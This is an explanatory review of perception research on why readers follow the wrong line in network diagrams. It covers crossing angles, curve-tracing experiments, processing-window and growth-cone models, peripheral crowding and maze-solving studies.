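# How nearby and crossing lines cause path-tracing errors in network diagrams

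## What it means to follow the wrong line in a diagram

A node-link diagram shows a network as points or boxes, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. The nodes represent things such as people, airports or computers, and the edges represent the connections between them. To learn what connects to what, a person has to follow the lines by eye. Where lines run close together or cross, people sometimes lose the line they were following and continue along another.

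In a simple network diagram, node B is one centimetre below node A. Node C is twenty centimetres directly to the right of A, and node D is the same distance directly to the right of B. One edge runs from A to D and another from B to C, so the two cross halfway. A reader who is asked whether A connects to C or to D follows the line from A as it slopes slightly down, but at the crossing switches to the line that slopes slightly up. The reader answers C. The correct answer is D, and the network has no edge between A and C.

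### Paths, distractors and angles

A path is a chain of edges, each starting at the node where the last one ended, so A–D–E is a path of two edges. Path tracing means following such a chain by eye from one node to another. *A Search Set Model of Path Tracing in Graphs* (Dawson, 2013) gives the example of a medical investigator who uses a diagram of known contacts between people to look for the shortest chain between two infected individuals. If the investigator's eye switches to another line, the chain they trace will include someone who was not part of the real one.

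Researchers who study language models also trace paths, in diagrams called attribution graphs. Each graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are pieces of the prompt's text, possible outputs, and features, which are directions or units inside the model that researchers interpret as one concept each. Each edge gives the estimated direct effect of one node on another. Readers trace chains of edges from a word in the prompt to the output because each chain is a candidate explanation of how the model produced that output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that these graphs often keep hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning.

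For someone tracing the edge from A to D, the edge from B to C is a distractor edge: it is not on the traced path, but it lies near the path, runs beside it or crosses it. The crossing angle is the smaller of the angles that two edges make where they cross, so it can never exceed 90 degrees. In the example it is just under 6 degrees, and the two lines stay within a millimetre of each other for about two centimetres. Put B and D twenty centimetres below A and C, instead of one, and the same two edges cross at a right angle and part at once. (Nearby lines are also harder to tell apart away from the point of gaze, an effect that vision scientists call crowding.)

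Local edge density is the number of edges in the area around the traced path, not in the whole drawing. As Dawson points out, a drawing that scores badly on every overall measure may still contain paths that are easy to trace because they run through an uncluttered region. It is less clear how large the area around the path should be. Dawson argues that it should include the wrong turns a person is likely to explore before finding the right path, and found that measurements over this wider area predicted task difficulty modestly better than measurements on the right path alone.

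*Edge-Path Bundling* (Wallinger, Noellenburg and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to calculate how much confusable edges could mislead a reader. A program divides a drawing into small squares and flags two edges wherever they come close together at an angle below 7.5 degrees. It then computes what share of the connections a reader could see would be false, given that the reader might swap the endpoints of any flagged pair. The two crossing edges in the example score 0.5 on their own, because A and B each seem to connect to both C and D, and half of these connections do not exist. A plain straight-line map of US air routes, with 235 airports and 2,101 edges, scores 0.59.

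The 0.59 measures how much opportunity the geometry gives for mistakes. It is not an error rate, because the calculation involved no readers, and people may avoid most of the mistakes they could make.

### Four ways to get a wrong answer

Most experiments on path tracing use the shortest-path task, in which the reader gives the smallest number of edges between two marked nodes. In the example, the answer for A and E is two, by way of D. A reader can fail in at least four ways, which need to be separated because an experimenter can't tell from a wrong answer alone which one occurred.

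The reader may switch from the traced edge to a distractor edge, as in the opening example, and arrive at the wrong node. This is called a wrong-edge error. People seem to know the risk. *An Eye Tracking Study into the Effects of Graph Layout* (Huang, 2008) reports that one participant remarked after the experiment that when the angle is small you have to be careful to "make sure you end up at the right node".

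A reader may also see an edge as joined to a node that it only passes. Suppose the line from A to D ran across a sixth node, F. A reader could take the line to stop there and conclude that A connects to F. This is false attachment, and it can happen without a second edge. A case occurred in a shortest-path experiment discussed later. To prevent this error, Dawson drew a thin white halo around every node. Edges that ended at the node ran over the halo and touched the node, while passing edges ran under the halo, leaving a small gap between edge and node.

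A reader can also follow every edge correctly and still choose a longer route. If the example had another chain of three edges from A to E, a reader who found that chain and stopped looking would answer three. In one of Huang's drawings, the shortest path between the marked nodes had three edges and no crossings, but it swung wide of the straight line between them. Fifteen of the sixteen participants first searched a four-edge path that ran closer to that line, and three of the sixteen gave a wrong answer. Huang calls this pull towards the straight line the geometric-path tendency, and writes that the eyes can "slip into" edges that lie near it. The phrase sounds like a wrong-edge error, but it also covers choosing badly among the real edges that lead away from a node, which wastes time or produces a longer route. A wrong-edge error happens between nodes, where the reader has no edge to choose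 and loses the line.

Finally, the reader may miscount. In an experiment described in *Establishing Aesthetics based on Human Graph Reading Behavior* (Huang, 2011), some participants gave wrong answers even though the largest network had only 11 nodes and 15 edges. Because the networks were so simple and nobody was under time pressure, Huang judged that these participants had most likely miscounted the edges or clicked the wrong button, and analysed only the response times.

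The discussion below covers wrong-edge errors and false attachments. In both, the reader believes in a connection that the network does not contain. A reader who takes a longer path than necessary or loses count may get the wrong number but has not misread a line.

### Response time and error rate

Experimenters usually measure response time, from when the drawing appears to when the participant answers, and error rate, the share of answers that are wrong. Huang complains that both measures treat the reader as a "black box" because they show the size of an effect but not where in the drawing the reader spent the time or how the error came about.

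It is tempting to treat the two as versions of one thing, so that a drawing that slows people down must also mislead them. Huang's sixteen participants are a useful check on this. They worked with two networks, each in three drawings. These are the results for the trials in which the two nodes were highlighted, with times that Huang calls medians in 2008 and averages in 2011:

| Network | Drawing | Time (seconds) | Wrong answers |
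|---|---|---|---|
| 32 nodes, 43 edges, only one path between the marked nodes | No crossings on the path | 6.81 | 0% |
| | Crossings near 90 degrees on the path | 14.74 | 0% |
| | Small-angle crossings on the path | 29.41 | 0% |
| 20 nodes, 32 edges, several paths between the marked nodes | Shortest path far from the straight line, 3 crossings in the whole drawing | 13.61 | 18.75% |
| | Shortest path near the straight line, 12 crossings in the whole drawing | 13.33 | 31.25% |
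| | Shortest path near the straight line, 37 crossings in the whole drawing | 16.07 | 0% |

With the larger network, people took more than four times as long when the path had small-angle crossings as when it had none, but they all answered correctly. The small-angle drawing also had more crossings, so Huang does not attribute the whole delay to the angle. In the eye-movement videos, people's gaze went back and forth around the crossing points because they were unsure which way the line went and were checking.

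The perfect score is partly due to the drawings, though. The edges that crossed the path belonged to a separate part of the network, with no connection to either marked node. A reader who followed one of them by mistake would have found no path to the target and would have had to turn back. Some of those 29 seconds may well have been spent making and correcting such errors, which in this kind of drawing add time but don't lead to wrong answers. In a denser network, where most nodes connect to most others by some route, readers could make the same mistake without noticing.

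The smaller network has the opposite pattern. The times for its three drawings do not differ significantly, but the number of people who answered wrongly ranges from zero to five out of sixteen. People were, if anything, quickest on the drawing with the most errors, and they made no errors on the one with 37 crossings. Sixteen people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the most likely cause of the errors is that people chose a path longer than the shortest one. The crossings on the shortest paths were close to right angles, and most people found the right path late in the drawing with the most errors. Participants answered by clicking a button, so we cannot confirm this from the answers alone.

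People can also be slow for reasons other than trouble following a line. In the earlier experiment with small networks, Huang found that people took 9.36 seconds on average when edges crossed the shortest path and 7.78 seconds when none did. In the videos, the extra eye movements fell mostly on other edges that led towards the target but were not on the path. The eyes passed smoothly through the crossings, most of which were close to 90 degrees. The participants were therefore slowed mostly by exploring real branches, although someone who had only the times would have concluded that the crossings delayed them.

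Error rates have a similar weakness when the experimenter sets a time limit. In a 1995 experiment reported in *Validating Graph Drawing Aesthetics*, Purchase, Cohen and James gave 49 computer science students drawings of one network with 16 nodes and 28 edges. The students had 45 seconds to answer three questions about each drawing, including one about the length of a shortest path. They made more errors as the number of crossings went from 6 to 24 to 42. But in pilot tests with a 75-second limit, most people got everything right, whatever the drawing. That suggests that many of the errors at 45 seconds came from people who needed longer, rather than from people who had finished and were mistaken. Purchase and colleagues planned to measure the time to a correct answer in later work.

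The shortest-path task can also miss errors, especially wrong-edge errors. Asked for the distance from A to E, a careful reader goes A–D–E and answers two. A reader who changes lines at the crossing goes A–C–E, along a first edge that does not exist, and also answers two, so the experimenter marks both as correct. Counting steps hides the error whenever the wrong path is as long as the right one, which must happen fairly often with short paths because there are so few possible answers. The task is still used. Mooney, Miller and colleagues recently used it to test whether people read a drawing better when distances on the page match distances in the network, and found that they do.

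One remedy is to ask for the path itself. Dawson had twelve people search 144 drawings, each with 75 nodes and 150 edges, for a shortest path that they knew to be two, three or four edges long. They had up to 90 seconds to search and then had to select every node on the path they had found. If they had only needed to report its length, guessing would have been right a third of the time. On average they succeeded in 58.7 percent of the trials, and the best of them in 79.2 percent. The failures still include people who took a longer route or ran out of time, but the selected nodes can help separate these errors. If two neighbouring nodes in a wrong answer have no edge between them, the person probably misread a line. If every pair has an edge, the person read the lines correctly but missed a shorter path.

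## Curve-tracing experiments: a nearby line slows the reader

In the 1980s, psychologists began using pictures much simpler than a network to test how people follow a line. In an experiment published in 1986, Jolicoeur, Ullman and Mackay showed people two winding curves that never touched. Two small crosses lay on the curves, and people had to decide as quickly as possible whether both crosses were on the same curve.

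One cross always appeared at the centre of the screen, where the person was already looking. When the second cross was on the same curve, it appeared at one of four distances along it, but its straight-line distance from the first was always 1.8 degrees of visual angle. (Visual angle measures how large something appears to the eye. One degree is about a centimetre seen from 57 centimetres away.) A cross farther along the curve was no farther from the person's gaze, so any extra response time had to come from the stretch of curve between the crosses.

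Jolicoeur and Ingleton (1991) summarise the results in *Size invariance in curve tracing*. People took longer the farther apart the crosses were along the curve, which suggests that they traced the curve from one cross to the other. Each extra stretch of curve added about the same amount of time whether the picture stayed up for two and a half seconds or vanished after a quarter of a second. The eyes can't follow a winding curve in a quarter of a second, so people must be able to trace one without moving their eyes.

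In later experiments, published in 1991, Jolicoeur, Ullman and Mackay covered the screen with evenly spaced parallel lines and asked people whether two dots were on the same line. Response time again rose with the distance between the dots, and it rose more steeply when the lines were closer together. A nearby line therefore slows people along the whole stretch they trace, so the delay grows with the length of the path. The lines were straight, so bends can't explain the difference. The same researchers also found that people trace a tightly curved line more slowly than a gently curved one of the same length.

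### The processing window

Jolicoeur, Ullman and Mackay explained the slowing with a window of processing that moves along the line. The purpose of the window is to prevent wrong-edge errors. The process they proposed goes roughly like this:

1. The window starts on the line at one of the dots.
2. It takes the largest size at which it still contains only one line. With two lines inside it, the visual system could continue along the wrong one.
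3. It moves along the line in steps. The size of the window limits the length of a step, because a longer jump could land on another line.
4. It repeats the step until it reaches the second dot or the line ends.

The separate steps are a simplification. Jolicoeur and Ingleton acknowledge that they are assuming a smoothly gliding window would also move faster when it is larger.

For example, a straight line might be 120 millimetres long, with a second line running parallel to it 10 millimetres away. If the window is a circle centred on the first line, it can reach 10 millimetres to each side before it touches the second line, so it is 20 millimetres wide. Moving one width at a time, it needs six steps to cover the first line. If the second line is only 5 millimetres away, the window can be only 10 millimetres wide and needs twelve steps.

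| Drawing | Length of line | Gap to next line | Width of window | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm | 6 |
| Second line moved closer | 120 mm | 5 mm | 10 mm | 12 |
| Original enlarged to twice its size | 240 mm | 20 mm | 40 mm | 6 |

Doubling the number of steps less than doubles the response time, because the person also needs time to see the dots, decide and press a button. Suppose those take 600 milliseconds in total and each step takes 22 milliseconds, an estimate from an experiment with shapes discussed below. Halving the gap then raises the tracing time from 132 to 264 milliseconds, but the total response time rises only from 732 to 864 milliseconds, or 18 percent. A small difference in total response time can therefore reflect a large difference in tracing speed.

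### Larger pictures take no longer

Jolicoeur and Ingleton tested the prediction in the last row of the table. If the window adjusts to the gap, enlarging the whole picture should not change the tracing time, because the window grows with the line. If tracing has a fixed speed, doubling the picture should double the time each stretch takes.

Jolicoeur and Ingleton ran three experiments, each with 32 students, using eight pairs of curves drawn in two sizes. The two dots were 2, 4, 6 or 8 degrees apart along the curve on the small patterns, and 4, 8, 12 or 16 degrees apart on the large ones. Response times rose by about the same amount with each step in distance in both sizes, so people covered roughly twice the visual angle in the same time on the large patterns. The researchers call this size invariance. When response times differed between sizes, people were usually slightly faster with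 the large patterns. In the third experiment they averaged 821 milliseconds with large patterns and 841 with small ones.

Knowing a pattern's size in advance made no difference to the tracing rate. In the first experiment, all patterns in a block of trials were the same size. In the second, the size changed at random, and in the third, it stayed the same from one trial to the next 80 percent of the time. The effect of distance was about the same in all three. People seem to adjust to the spacing almost as soon as they see the picture.

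These experiments can't show on their own that the gap sets the tracing speed, because enlarging a curve also makes its bends gentler, which speeds up tracing too. The parallel-line experiment is better evidence for the gap's effect because its lines had no bends.

Size invariance also has other possible explanations. People might mentally enlarge a small pattern before tracing it at a fixed speed. Jolicoeur and Ingleton could not rule this out, but they point out that enlarging the pattern would also lengthen the line to be traced, which seems counterproductive. Pringle and Egeth, who had found the same invariance with arcs of a circle in 1988, suggested that tracing may be like hand movements, which people make more slowly when they have to be more precise. On that view, a narrow gap slows tracing because it leaves less room for error, and the explanation doesn't require a window that changes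 size.

Size invariance suggests that zooming in on a network diagram will not by itself speed up tracing if the lines are already easy to see, because zooming lengthens the lines by the same factor as it widens the gaps. However, the experiments covered only a twofold range of sizes, and the lines were clearly visible even in the small patterns.

### The zoom lens

In most of these experiments, people took longer to trace some stretches of the curve than others of the same length, so response time did not rise linearly with distance. McCormick and Jolicoeur suspected that the window changes size during tracing, like a zoom lens, so that people trace faster where the second curve is farther away.

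Response times in Jolicoeur and Ingleton's experiments differed depending on whether the second curve entered the first loop of the traced curve. In four of the eight pairs, one end of the second curve reached inside the loop, and response time rose in a nearly straight line. In the other four, the second curve stayed outside the loop, and the rise was much less even. On the zoom-lens account, a curve inside the loop keeps the window small from the start, so tracing is slow throughout. If the inside of the loop is empty, the window can open up there and cover the first stretch faster.

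The curves in the two groups also had different shapes, which could have caused the difference. McCormick and Jolicoeur therefore ran two experiments in which they paired each traced curve equally often with a second curve inside the loop and with one outside it, so the traced curve's length and bends were the same in both cases. Jolicoeur and Ingleton report that response times again rose linearly only when the second curve was inside. This is some of the best evidence that tracing speed depends on the space around each part of a line rather than the average spacing of the whole picture.

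### How often people chose wrongly

Jolicoeur and Ingleton also recorded wrong answers. Half of the people in each experiment could look at the pattern until they answered, while the other half saw it for only 200 milliseconds. These are the error rates in the first experiment for trials in which both dots were on the same curve, averaged over the two pattern sizes and the order of testing:

| Distance between the dots along the curve | Unlimited viewing | 200 milliseconds |
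|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| 2 units | 1.1% | 6.6% |
| 3 units | 2.2% | 9.8% |
| 4 units | 5.0% | 19.8% |

Errors rose with distance in both groups, but much more in the group that saw the picture only briefly. Jolicoeur and Ingleton suggest that these people were tracing from a memory that had partly faded by the time they reached the far end. The brief-view group also tended to answer faster, so they may have traded some accuracy for speed.

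The mistake in all of these trials was to answer "different" when the dots were on the same curve. A person who switched to the other curve and did not find the second dot there might well give that answer, but so might a person who gave up or ran out of memory. Answering "same" when the dots are on different curves is closer to a wrong-edge error, because the person believes the dots are connected when they are not. People did this in 3.1, 3.6 and 3.8 percent of such trials in the three experiments, with both viewing conditions combined. Some of these answers were probably guesses or wrong button presses, so people probably followed the wrong curve to a false connection less often than that.

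Tracing speed clearly depended on spacing in these experiments, but the evidence that closer curves led to more errors is weak and limited to brief viewing. The gap between curves in the small patterns was half that in the large ones, yet error rates did not differ significantly with unlimited viewing. In the first experiment, people who saw the patterns for 200 milliseconds made errors on 11.4 percent of the small "same" patterns and 9.4 percent of the large ones, a difference that only just reached significance. The third experiment found no reliable effect of size on errors. The small patterns also had shorter lines, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the gap.

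The procedure also kept errors low. People had to answer 15 of 16 practice trials correctly before starting the real trials, and the instructions asked them to make as few errors as possible. If the window explanation is right, people avoid switching to a nearby line by slowing down beside it, and someone in a hurry might not slow down enough.

### Recordings from the visual cortex

The processing window describes what people do, but not how the brain does it. *A Growth-Cone Model for the Spread of Object-Based Attention during Contour Grouping* (Pooresmaeili and Roelfsema, 2014) offers an explanation based on receptive fields. A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the visual scene that the neuron responds to. Receptive fields are small in the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first receives signals from the eyes, and larger in later visual areas.

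In this kind of experiment, a monkey looks at a point on a screen while two curves appear, one of which starts at that point. The monkey has to move its eyes to the other end of that curve. Researchers record neurons whose receptive fields lie on one curve or the other. Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema (2026), in *How the visual brain can learn to parse images*, describe the usual pattern. At first, neurons respond about equally to both curves. Neurons with receptive fields on the connected curve then start to fire more strongly. This happens later for neurons farther along the curve, so the extra activity spreads from the starting point towards the end. It spreads at a speed comparable to that of human tracing, according to *Layer-specificity in the effects of attention and working memory*.

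Pooresmaeili and Roelfsema added a bottleneck, a place where the second curve came close to the one the monkey was tracing. Narrowing the gap there delayed the extra activity only at neurons whose receptive fields were beyond the bottleneck. So the second curve slowed the spread of activity at the bottleneck, which delayed its arrival along the rest of the traced curve.

The delay beyond a narrow gap helps distinguish this mechanism from another that Pooresmaeili and Roelfsema discuss. Neurons in higher areas might recognise the shape of the whole curve and send back a signal that strengthens the response to all its parts at once. We would not expect such a signal to arrive later beyond a narrow gap. The two mechanisms could still work together, for instance when the shape is familiar.

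In the growth-cone model, activity can spread in several visual areas at the same time. Where the curves are far apart, a neuron with a large receptive field can cover a long piece of one curve without touching the other. Connections between such neurons also span larger distances in the scene, so the activity needs few steps. Where the curves are close, a large receptive field would cover both, and the activity might spread from one curve to the other. Tracing then depends on neurons with small receptive fields, whose connections span only short distances. Activity advances fastest through the neurons whose receptive fields almost touch the second curve, and these serve as the adjustable window. Size invariance follows because a person who moves closer to the screen sees longer curves but also wider gaps, so neurons with larger receptive fields can carry the activity.

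### Testing the growth cone on people

In *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans*, Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema tested whether the model works for filled shapes as well as thin lines. Participants judged whether two marks were on the same shape or different ones. To predict the time this took, the researchers found the largest circle that fitted around each point without touching the outline, and assumed that attention spreads at a speed proportional to the circle's size. The predicted time to cross a path is then proportional to the sum of the lengths of many short stretches, each divided by the width of the circle there.

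In one experiment, 30 people looked at two adjacent wedges. The model explained 72 percent of the variation in response times between positions, while the straight-line distance between the marks explained 49 percent. Each additional patch the size of one circle added about 22 milliseconds to the response time, compared with 24 milliseconds in an experiment with scrambled cartoon outlines. People in the wedge experiments answered correctly in 93 to 94 percent of trials, and there was no sign that they gave up accuracy for speed.

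The delay near an outline seems to occur because edges slow the spread of attention, at least in these pictures, rather than because the outline makes the mark harder to see. Jeurissen and colleagues had eleven people report the colour of the mark, which did not require them to follow the shape. Distance from the outline had no significant effect on their response times.

The model did less well with richer pictures. It explained 58 percent of the variation for scrambled outlines and 41 percent for recognisable ones, but for colour pictures and cartoons with lines inside the shapes it was no better than the competing models. This may be partly because the researchers calculated the circles from the outer outlines alone. A network diagram contains colours, labels and many lines that are not on the path, so gap width is unlikely to explain all the variation in how long people take to read it.

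### Neural-network models

Two recent computer models carry out the growth-cone process step by step. In *A model of thalamo-cortical interaction for incremental binding in mental contour-tracing*, Schmid and Neumann (2025) simulated several visual areas connected to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. Each simulated neuron raises its activity only when three signals coincide: evidence of a line at its location, support from the surrounding context, and input from the thalamus marking the location as part of the attended object. In the simulations, activity spread along the line with the timing that the growth-cone model predicts. The simulations reproduced a range of experimental findings with the same model settings throughout.

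Mollard and colleagues trained a neural network to trace curves. It has four grids, whose units cover squares 1, 3, 9 and 27 pixels wide. One set of units detects whether everything in a square belongs to a single connected, straight piece of line. If so, a second set can spread activity through that square. If not, the first set blocks the spread at that scale, and the activity has to go through a finer grid. The network used coarser scales when curves were far apart and finer ones when they were close. After training on short curves, it could also trace longer ones.

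The block stops activity from spreading onto the other curve. If a coarse unit did not block activity when two curves ran through its square, activity could spread along both, and the network could select the wrong endpoint. Wrong-edge errors could arise this way, although the model does not establish that people make them this way.

The network's choice of scale is weaker evidence than it first appears, because its dependence on spacing was partly built in. Mollard and colleagues trained the tracing part by rewarding correct choices, much as experimenters train monkeys. But they trained the checking units separately, giving them the right answer for each scale so that they would stay silent whenever a square was ambiguous. The model shows that the growth-cone process can trace curves and that a network can learn to use it. It doesn't show that the brain has to learn the same rule.

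### Does attention move or spread?

Researchers disagree about whether attention stays on the part of the line that a person has already traced. It may move along the line like a window, leaving each stretch behind. Houtkamp, Scholte, Roelfsema and their colleagues argued in papers from 2001 and 2003 that attention instead gradually spreads from the starting point to cover the whole line. The monkey recordings support them. Schmid and Neumann point out that neurons stay more active once their activity has risen, so by the end activity is higher along the whole curve. A moving window should raise activity in only one stretch at a time.

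Crundall, Dewhurst and Underwood (2008), in *Does attention move or spread during mental curve tracing?*, found evidence against the idea that attention stays on the part of a line already traced. In three experiments, they asked people to trace one of two intertwined lines to its target. On half the trials, the lines changed partway through, hidden by a brief mask, in a way that reversed the correct answer. The change was usually near the top of the traced line. If attention still covered the traced part, people should have been able to notice the change at any point, but they found it harder to notice when it came late, after they had traced that part of the line.

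These results may be compatible. Extra activity in the visual cortex might mark the pieces of a line as belonging together even if too little attention remains there for a person to notice a change. Attention to the earlier part of the line could also weaken without disappearing. Crundall and colleagues' results count against the claim that people attend equally to the whole traced line, but they don't show that the brain keeps no record of the line.

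Tracing slows beside a nearby line whether the reader's attention stays on the earlier part of the path or moves on. The difference could matter more after a mistake. A reader who still attends to the earlier part might notice that it does not join up with the line they are now on, while one whose attention has moved on would have to go back and trace the path again.

### What two smooth curves leave out

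In these experiments a person never has to choose between branches, because a curve has no nodes along it. The task also has only two possible answers, so someone who loses the line and guesses will be right half the time.

The pictures are small as well. Jolicoeur and Ingleton's large patterns were about 8 degrees across, and people could trace them without moving their eyes. A diagram 40 centimetres wide, seen from 60 centimetres away, covers about 37 degrees. Its readers have to move their eyes, and they see much of the diagram in peripheral vision, where crowding makes neighbouring lines harder to separate.

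It is also unclear how far the results apply to a path with many lines around it. If the window account is right, the nearest line sets the size of the window, so adding lines behind it should not slow the reader further. An experiment with only two curves cannot test this, and neither can the parallel-line experiment, because moving evenly spaced lines closer together both brings the nearest line closer and puts more lines in the same area.

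Converging lines are a harder case for the model. In the network from the beginning of this report, the edge from A to D starts one centimetre from the edge between B and C and meets it after ten centimetres. If we again take the window to be a circle as wide as the gap allows, and ignore the nodes, the first five centimetres take about three and a half steps. The gap is then half as wide, so the next two and a half centimetres take the same number of steps. The gap halves again, so the next one and a quarter centimetres do too. Most of the delay should therefore come just before the lines meet.

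Where the lines meet, the gap is zero, so no window can contain one line without the other. If people followed only this rule, they would stop tracing there. They do get past crossings, so they must use other information, most likely the direction the line was already going.

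## Maze solving and crowding in peripheral vision

Someone reading a large network diagram sees most of it in peripheral vision, away from the point of gaze. Lines are hard to tell apart there, mainly because of crowding, in which people fail to recognise an object or separate it from its neighbours when other objects are close to it.

Crowding is different from poor acuity, which is a failure to see fine detail. *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* (Strasburger, 2020) illustrates the difference with a picture of ducks. Someone looking at a cross in the middle can see which way a single duck about 4 degrees to the left is facing. An identical duck at the same distance on the right stands among other ducks, and its direction is hard to make out. Acuity can't explain the difference, because the two ducks are the same size and equally far from the cross.

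Crowding also worsens faster than acuity with distance from the point of gaze. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers* (Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues, 2023) cites measurements showing that the smallest letter people can read doubles in size by about 2.7 degrees from the point of gaze, while the spacing they need between a letter and its neighbours doubles within half a degree. A line in a diagram can therefore be dark and thick enough to see from the corner of the eye but still be impossible to pick out from the lines beside it.

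### Bouma's rule

In 1970 Herman Bouma showed people letters to the left or right of the point where they were looking, for a fifth of a second. Some letters stood alone and others had an x on each side. Coates, Ludowici and Chung (2021) re-examined his data in *The generality of the critical spacing for crowded optotypes*. At 5 degrees from the point of gaze, people identified about 80 percent of the lone letters. They did just as well when a gap of about 2.4 degrees separated the letter from each x, but with a gap of about 1.5 degrees they identified fewer than 60 percent. Since 2.4 is about half of 5, Bouma concluded that neighbours interfere with a letter when they are closer to it than roughly half its distance from the point of gaze.

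The fraction depends on how much interference a researcher will accept. Coates and colleagues calculated from Bouma's data that people did 90 percent as well as they did with lone letters when the spacing was 0.6 to 0.7 of the distance from gaze, and 60 percent as well when it was 0.15 to 0.3. Kurzawski and colleagues adjusted results from several laboratories to a common standard and got 0.35 for Bouma's data, 0.24 for their own 50 participants and an average of 0.30 across five modern studies. Half is therefore a cautious value, near the spacing at which neighbours start to interfere.

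The measured fraction also depends on whether people keep their eyes still. Kurzawski and colleagues found an average of 0.20 at 5 degrees to the left and right in 50 people whose gaze they monitored, and 0.12 in 100 people whose gaze they did not monitor. The second figure was probably lower because some of those people glanced towards where they expected the letter.

All of these fractions are for radial neighbours, which lie on the line from the point of gaze through the letter. Tangential neighbours lie to either side of that line and interfere less, so people needed only 0.55 times as much spacing. When someone follows an edge that leads straight away from the point of gaze, a parallel edge beside it is a tangential neighbour. If the person is looking at a point to the left of a bundle of vertical edges, the edges are radial neighbours and should interfere at wider spacings.

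Suppose two parallel lines are half a degree apart, which is 4.4 millimetres on a screen 50 centimetres away. Under Bouma's rule they interfere wherever half a degree is less than half the distance from gaze, so they should become hard to separate beyond 1 degree, or 8.7 millimetres. The other fractions give a larger area of clear vision, though still a small one:

| Position of the neighbouring line | Fraction | Distance from gaze at which interference starts | On a screen at 50 cm |
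|---|---|---|---|
| Radial, Bouma's rule | 0.5 | 1.0 degree | 9 mm |
| Radial, average of five modern studies | 0.30 | 1.7 degrees | 15 mm |
| Tangential, 0.55 times that average | 0.165 | 3.0 degrees | 26 mm |

Enlarging the drawing does not help, because the rule is a ratio. Doubling the drawing's size doubles the gap between two lines, but it also doubles their distance from the point the person is looking at.

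The example treats lines as if they were letters. Beerens and Bouma (1970) give some support for this in *Asymmetry and symmetry in eccentric line interaction*, where they report that short line segments interfere with each other over the same distance as letters do. As with letters, a neighbour on the far side of the target from the point of gaze interferes more than one on the near side. But edges are long and often come in bundles, and Coates and colleagues warn that crowding between lines depends heavily on how they are arranged. Adding neighbours can even reduce crowding if they form a visible group that excludes the target. Strasburger points out that the rule therefore can't predict crowding in every picture, although more space still helps if everything else stays the same. The rule also fails very close to the point of gaze, where half the distance to that point is almost zero and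 even overlapping letters would count as far enough apart.

Lines in peripheral vision can also seem to disappear. In *Hidden by bias*, Yildirim, Coates and Sayim (2021) showed each person three closely spaced lines once, 10 degrees from the point of gaze, and asked what they saw. About 62 percent reported two lines and 36 percent reported three. The researchers call this redundancy masking and think it is related to crowding but distinct from it. The result depended on what else people saw during the experiment. When the three lines appeared repeatedly among sets of one to five similar lines, people reported two lines in 6 percent of trials and on average reported slightly more than three. When the other images showed different shapes, people again mostly reported two. Someone reading a network diagram sees many similar lines, so it is unclear which result would apply. If an edge seems to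 disappear from a bundle, it could be the one the reader is following.

### Mazes with thick paths and wavy walls

A maze is somewhat closer to a network diagram than two curves are, because its paths have branches and dead ends. In *Effects of maze appearance on maze solving*, Semizer, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether crowding slows people down when they follow a path through a maze. They kept the routes the same and changed only how the mazes looked.

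In the first experiment, 24 people saw mazes that were 8 degrees across and divided into five by five cells. They had to decide whether a path led from a dot in the top left corner to a diamond in the bottom right, which it did in half of the mazes. The maze stayed on the screen until they answered, and they could move their eyes freely. The researchers drew each maze in three versions, with paths 0.3, 0.8 or 1.3 degrees wide. The mazes were all the same size, so wider paths meant thinner walls, and the centres of neighbouring paths were always about 1.6 degrees apart.

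In the second experiment, another 24 people did the same task with new mazes, which had medium or thick paths and straight or wavy walls. These are the average times for correct answers, with the error rates:

| Experiment | Mazes | Time (seconds) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thin paths | 0.82 | 2% |
| | Medium paths | 0.87 | 2% |
| | Thick paths | 1.00 | 1% |
| 2 | Medium paths, both kinds of wall | 0.99 | 2–3% |
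| | Thick paths, both kinds of wall | 1.15 | 2–3% |
| | Straight walls, both widths | 1.02 | 2% |
| | Wavy walls, both widths | 1.12 | 3% |

(The researchers analysed logarithms of the times and give no unit beside these averages, but their charts are in seconds.)

People were slower with thicker paths in both experiments, and slower with wavy walls than with straight ones. Error rates did not differ significantly. People nearly always solved the maze, whereas guessing would have produced 50 percent errors. Semizer and colleagues did not record eye movements, so we don't know whether people spent the extra time on more glances, longer glances or going back over the path.

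Crowding predicts the effect of the wavy walls, since neighbours with more complicated shapes usually cause more crowding. But in the processing-window account, a window moves along the path and shrinks to keep other paths out. This account might also predict the effect, because the window has to shrink at bends too.

The effect of path width is harder to explain with crowding. Semizer and colleagues expected width to matter but could not predict the direction, because earlier experiments had found that thicker lines can make crowding either worse or better. Width should have no effect under Bouma's rule alone, since the centres of the paths were equally far apart in all the mazes. The researchers think thick paths may crowd each other more, but they prefer a different explanation. People tend to see the smaller of two areas as an object and the larger one as background, so a thin path may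 be easier to see as a shape. They proposed this after seeing the results, and it still needs to be tested separately.

Whether the processing window can explain the effect of path width depends on what limits the window. People solved the mazes with the thickest paths slowest. If the window stops at the walls, the opposite should have happened, because the window would be largest in those mazes and a larger window should make solving faster. If the window can extend across the walls to the next path, it would be about 2.9 degrees wide in the mazes with thin paths and 1.9 degrees wide in those with thick paths, which fits the order of the solving times. But that window would include the walls and anything drawn on them, and the processing window was supposed to contain only the path.

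Semizer and colleagues also considered a compromise in which the window extends across plain walls but stays inside the path when the walls are wavy. If that were true, people would have solved wavy mazes faster with thick paths than with medium ones, but they were slower with thick paths.

In a network diagram the space between edges is usually blank, so it is more natural to assume that the window stops at the next edge. The result does not show that designers should draw thin edges, because Semizer and colleagues advise against applying it even to more elaborate mazes, and nobody in their experiments had to follow a thin line across other lines.

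### Crowding compared with the processing window

Both accounts predict that people have more trouble when lines are closer together or more tightly curved. They also predict that enlarging the whole picture makes little difference, because the window in one account grows with the gaps and Bouma's rule, in the other, is a ratio.

The crowding account and the original window account differ most on the effect of distance from gaze. Suppose a person keeps looking at one end of two long parallel lines with a constant gap. If crowding limits tracing, the lines should become harder to separate farther from that end. In the original window account, only the gap and the bends matter, so tracing should be equally fast everywhere.

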